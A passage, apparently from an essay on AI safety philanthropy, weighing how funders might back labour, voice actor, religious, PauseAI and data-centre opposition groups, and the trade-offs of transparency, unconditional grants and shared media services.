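Leicht favours narrow groups that speak for one constituency, such as Encode, and thinks a mistake by such a group does less damage to AI safety experts because the public doesn't see it as mainly a safety group. This advantage conflicts with openness about funding. A labor group that publishes a large grant from Coefficient will look more like a safety group, though hiding the grant risks something worse. The conflict is smaller if AI safety money is a minor part of the group's income.

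Some campaigners instead want funders to move quickly to support existing groups that resist AI. They have proposed funding voice actors, technology workers, investigators, Christian groups and organisations that warn of extinction, because they think support from across the political spectrum would stop the issue from becoming partisan. They want the grants to be unconditional, because these groups already suspect people in AI safety of being too close to technology billionaires. The Future of Life Institute has since funded two of the groups they suggested, the National Association of Voice Actors and PauseAI's American branch.

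They made this case in 2025, when they thought an AI market crash might soon weaken the companies and leave no time for slow organising. The crash hasn't come, and Anthropic is now worth more than a trillion dollars, so funders have time to find out what each group wants before paying it. The argument for unconditional money doesn't depend on a crash, but it is weaker for a donor who wants a specific law, because d could be very high for a group that wants to stop AI altogether or thinks talk of catastrophe is hype.

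The Counterfactual proposes funding services that many groups could share, such as polling, advertising and a professional media operation, with named donors. It argues that this isn't astroturfing because the groups' grievances are real. Grantmakers who funded shared services wouldn't have to assess each union or parents' group separately. But whoever runs the media operation has to choose which grievances to advertise, so the groups would need a say in that choice, or the funder would end up speaking for them.

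Opponents of data centres are the hardest choice. They are numerous and angry, but they already have at least one willing funder, so an AI safety donor's money would probably add less there. The Climate Emergency Fund, which supports disruptive climate protest, has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups planning campaigns around data centres and AI, according to Common Dreams (2026). The blogger Andy Masley thinks the backlash is a good chance to interest more people in AI but unlikely to make AI safer by itself, and he objects to the misleading statistics behind much of it. Paying to block data centres could also alienate construction unions, whose members build them.
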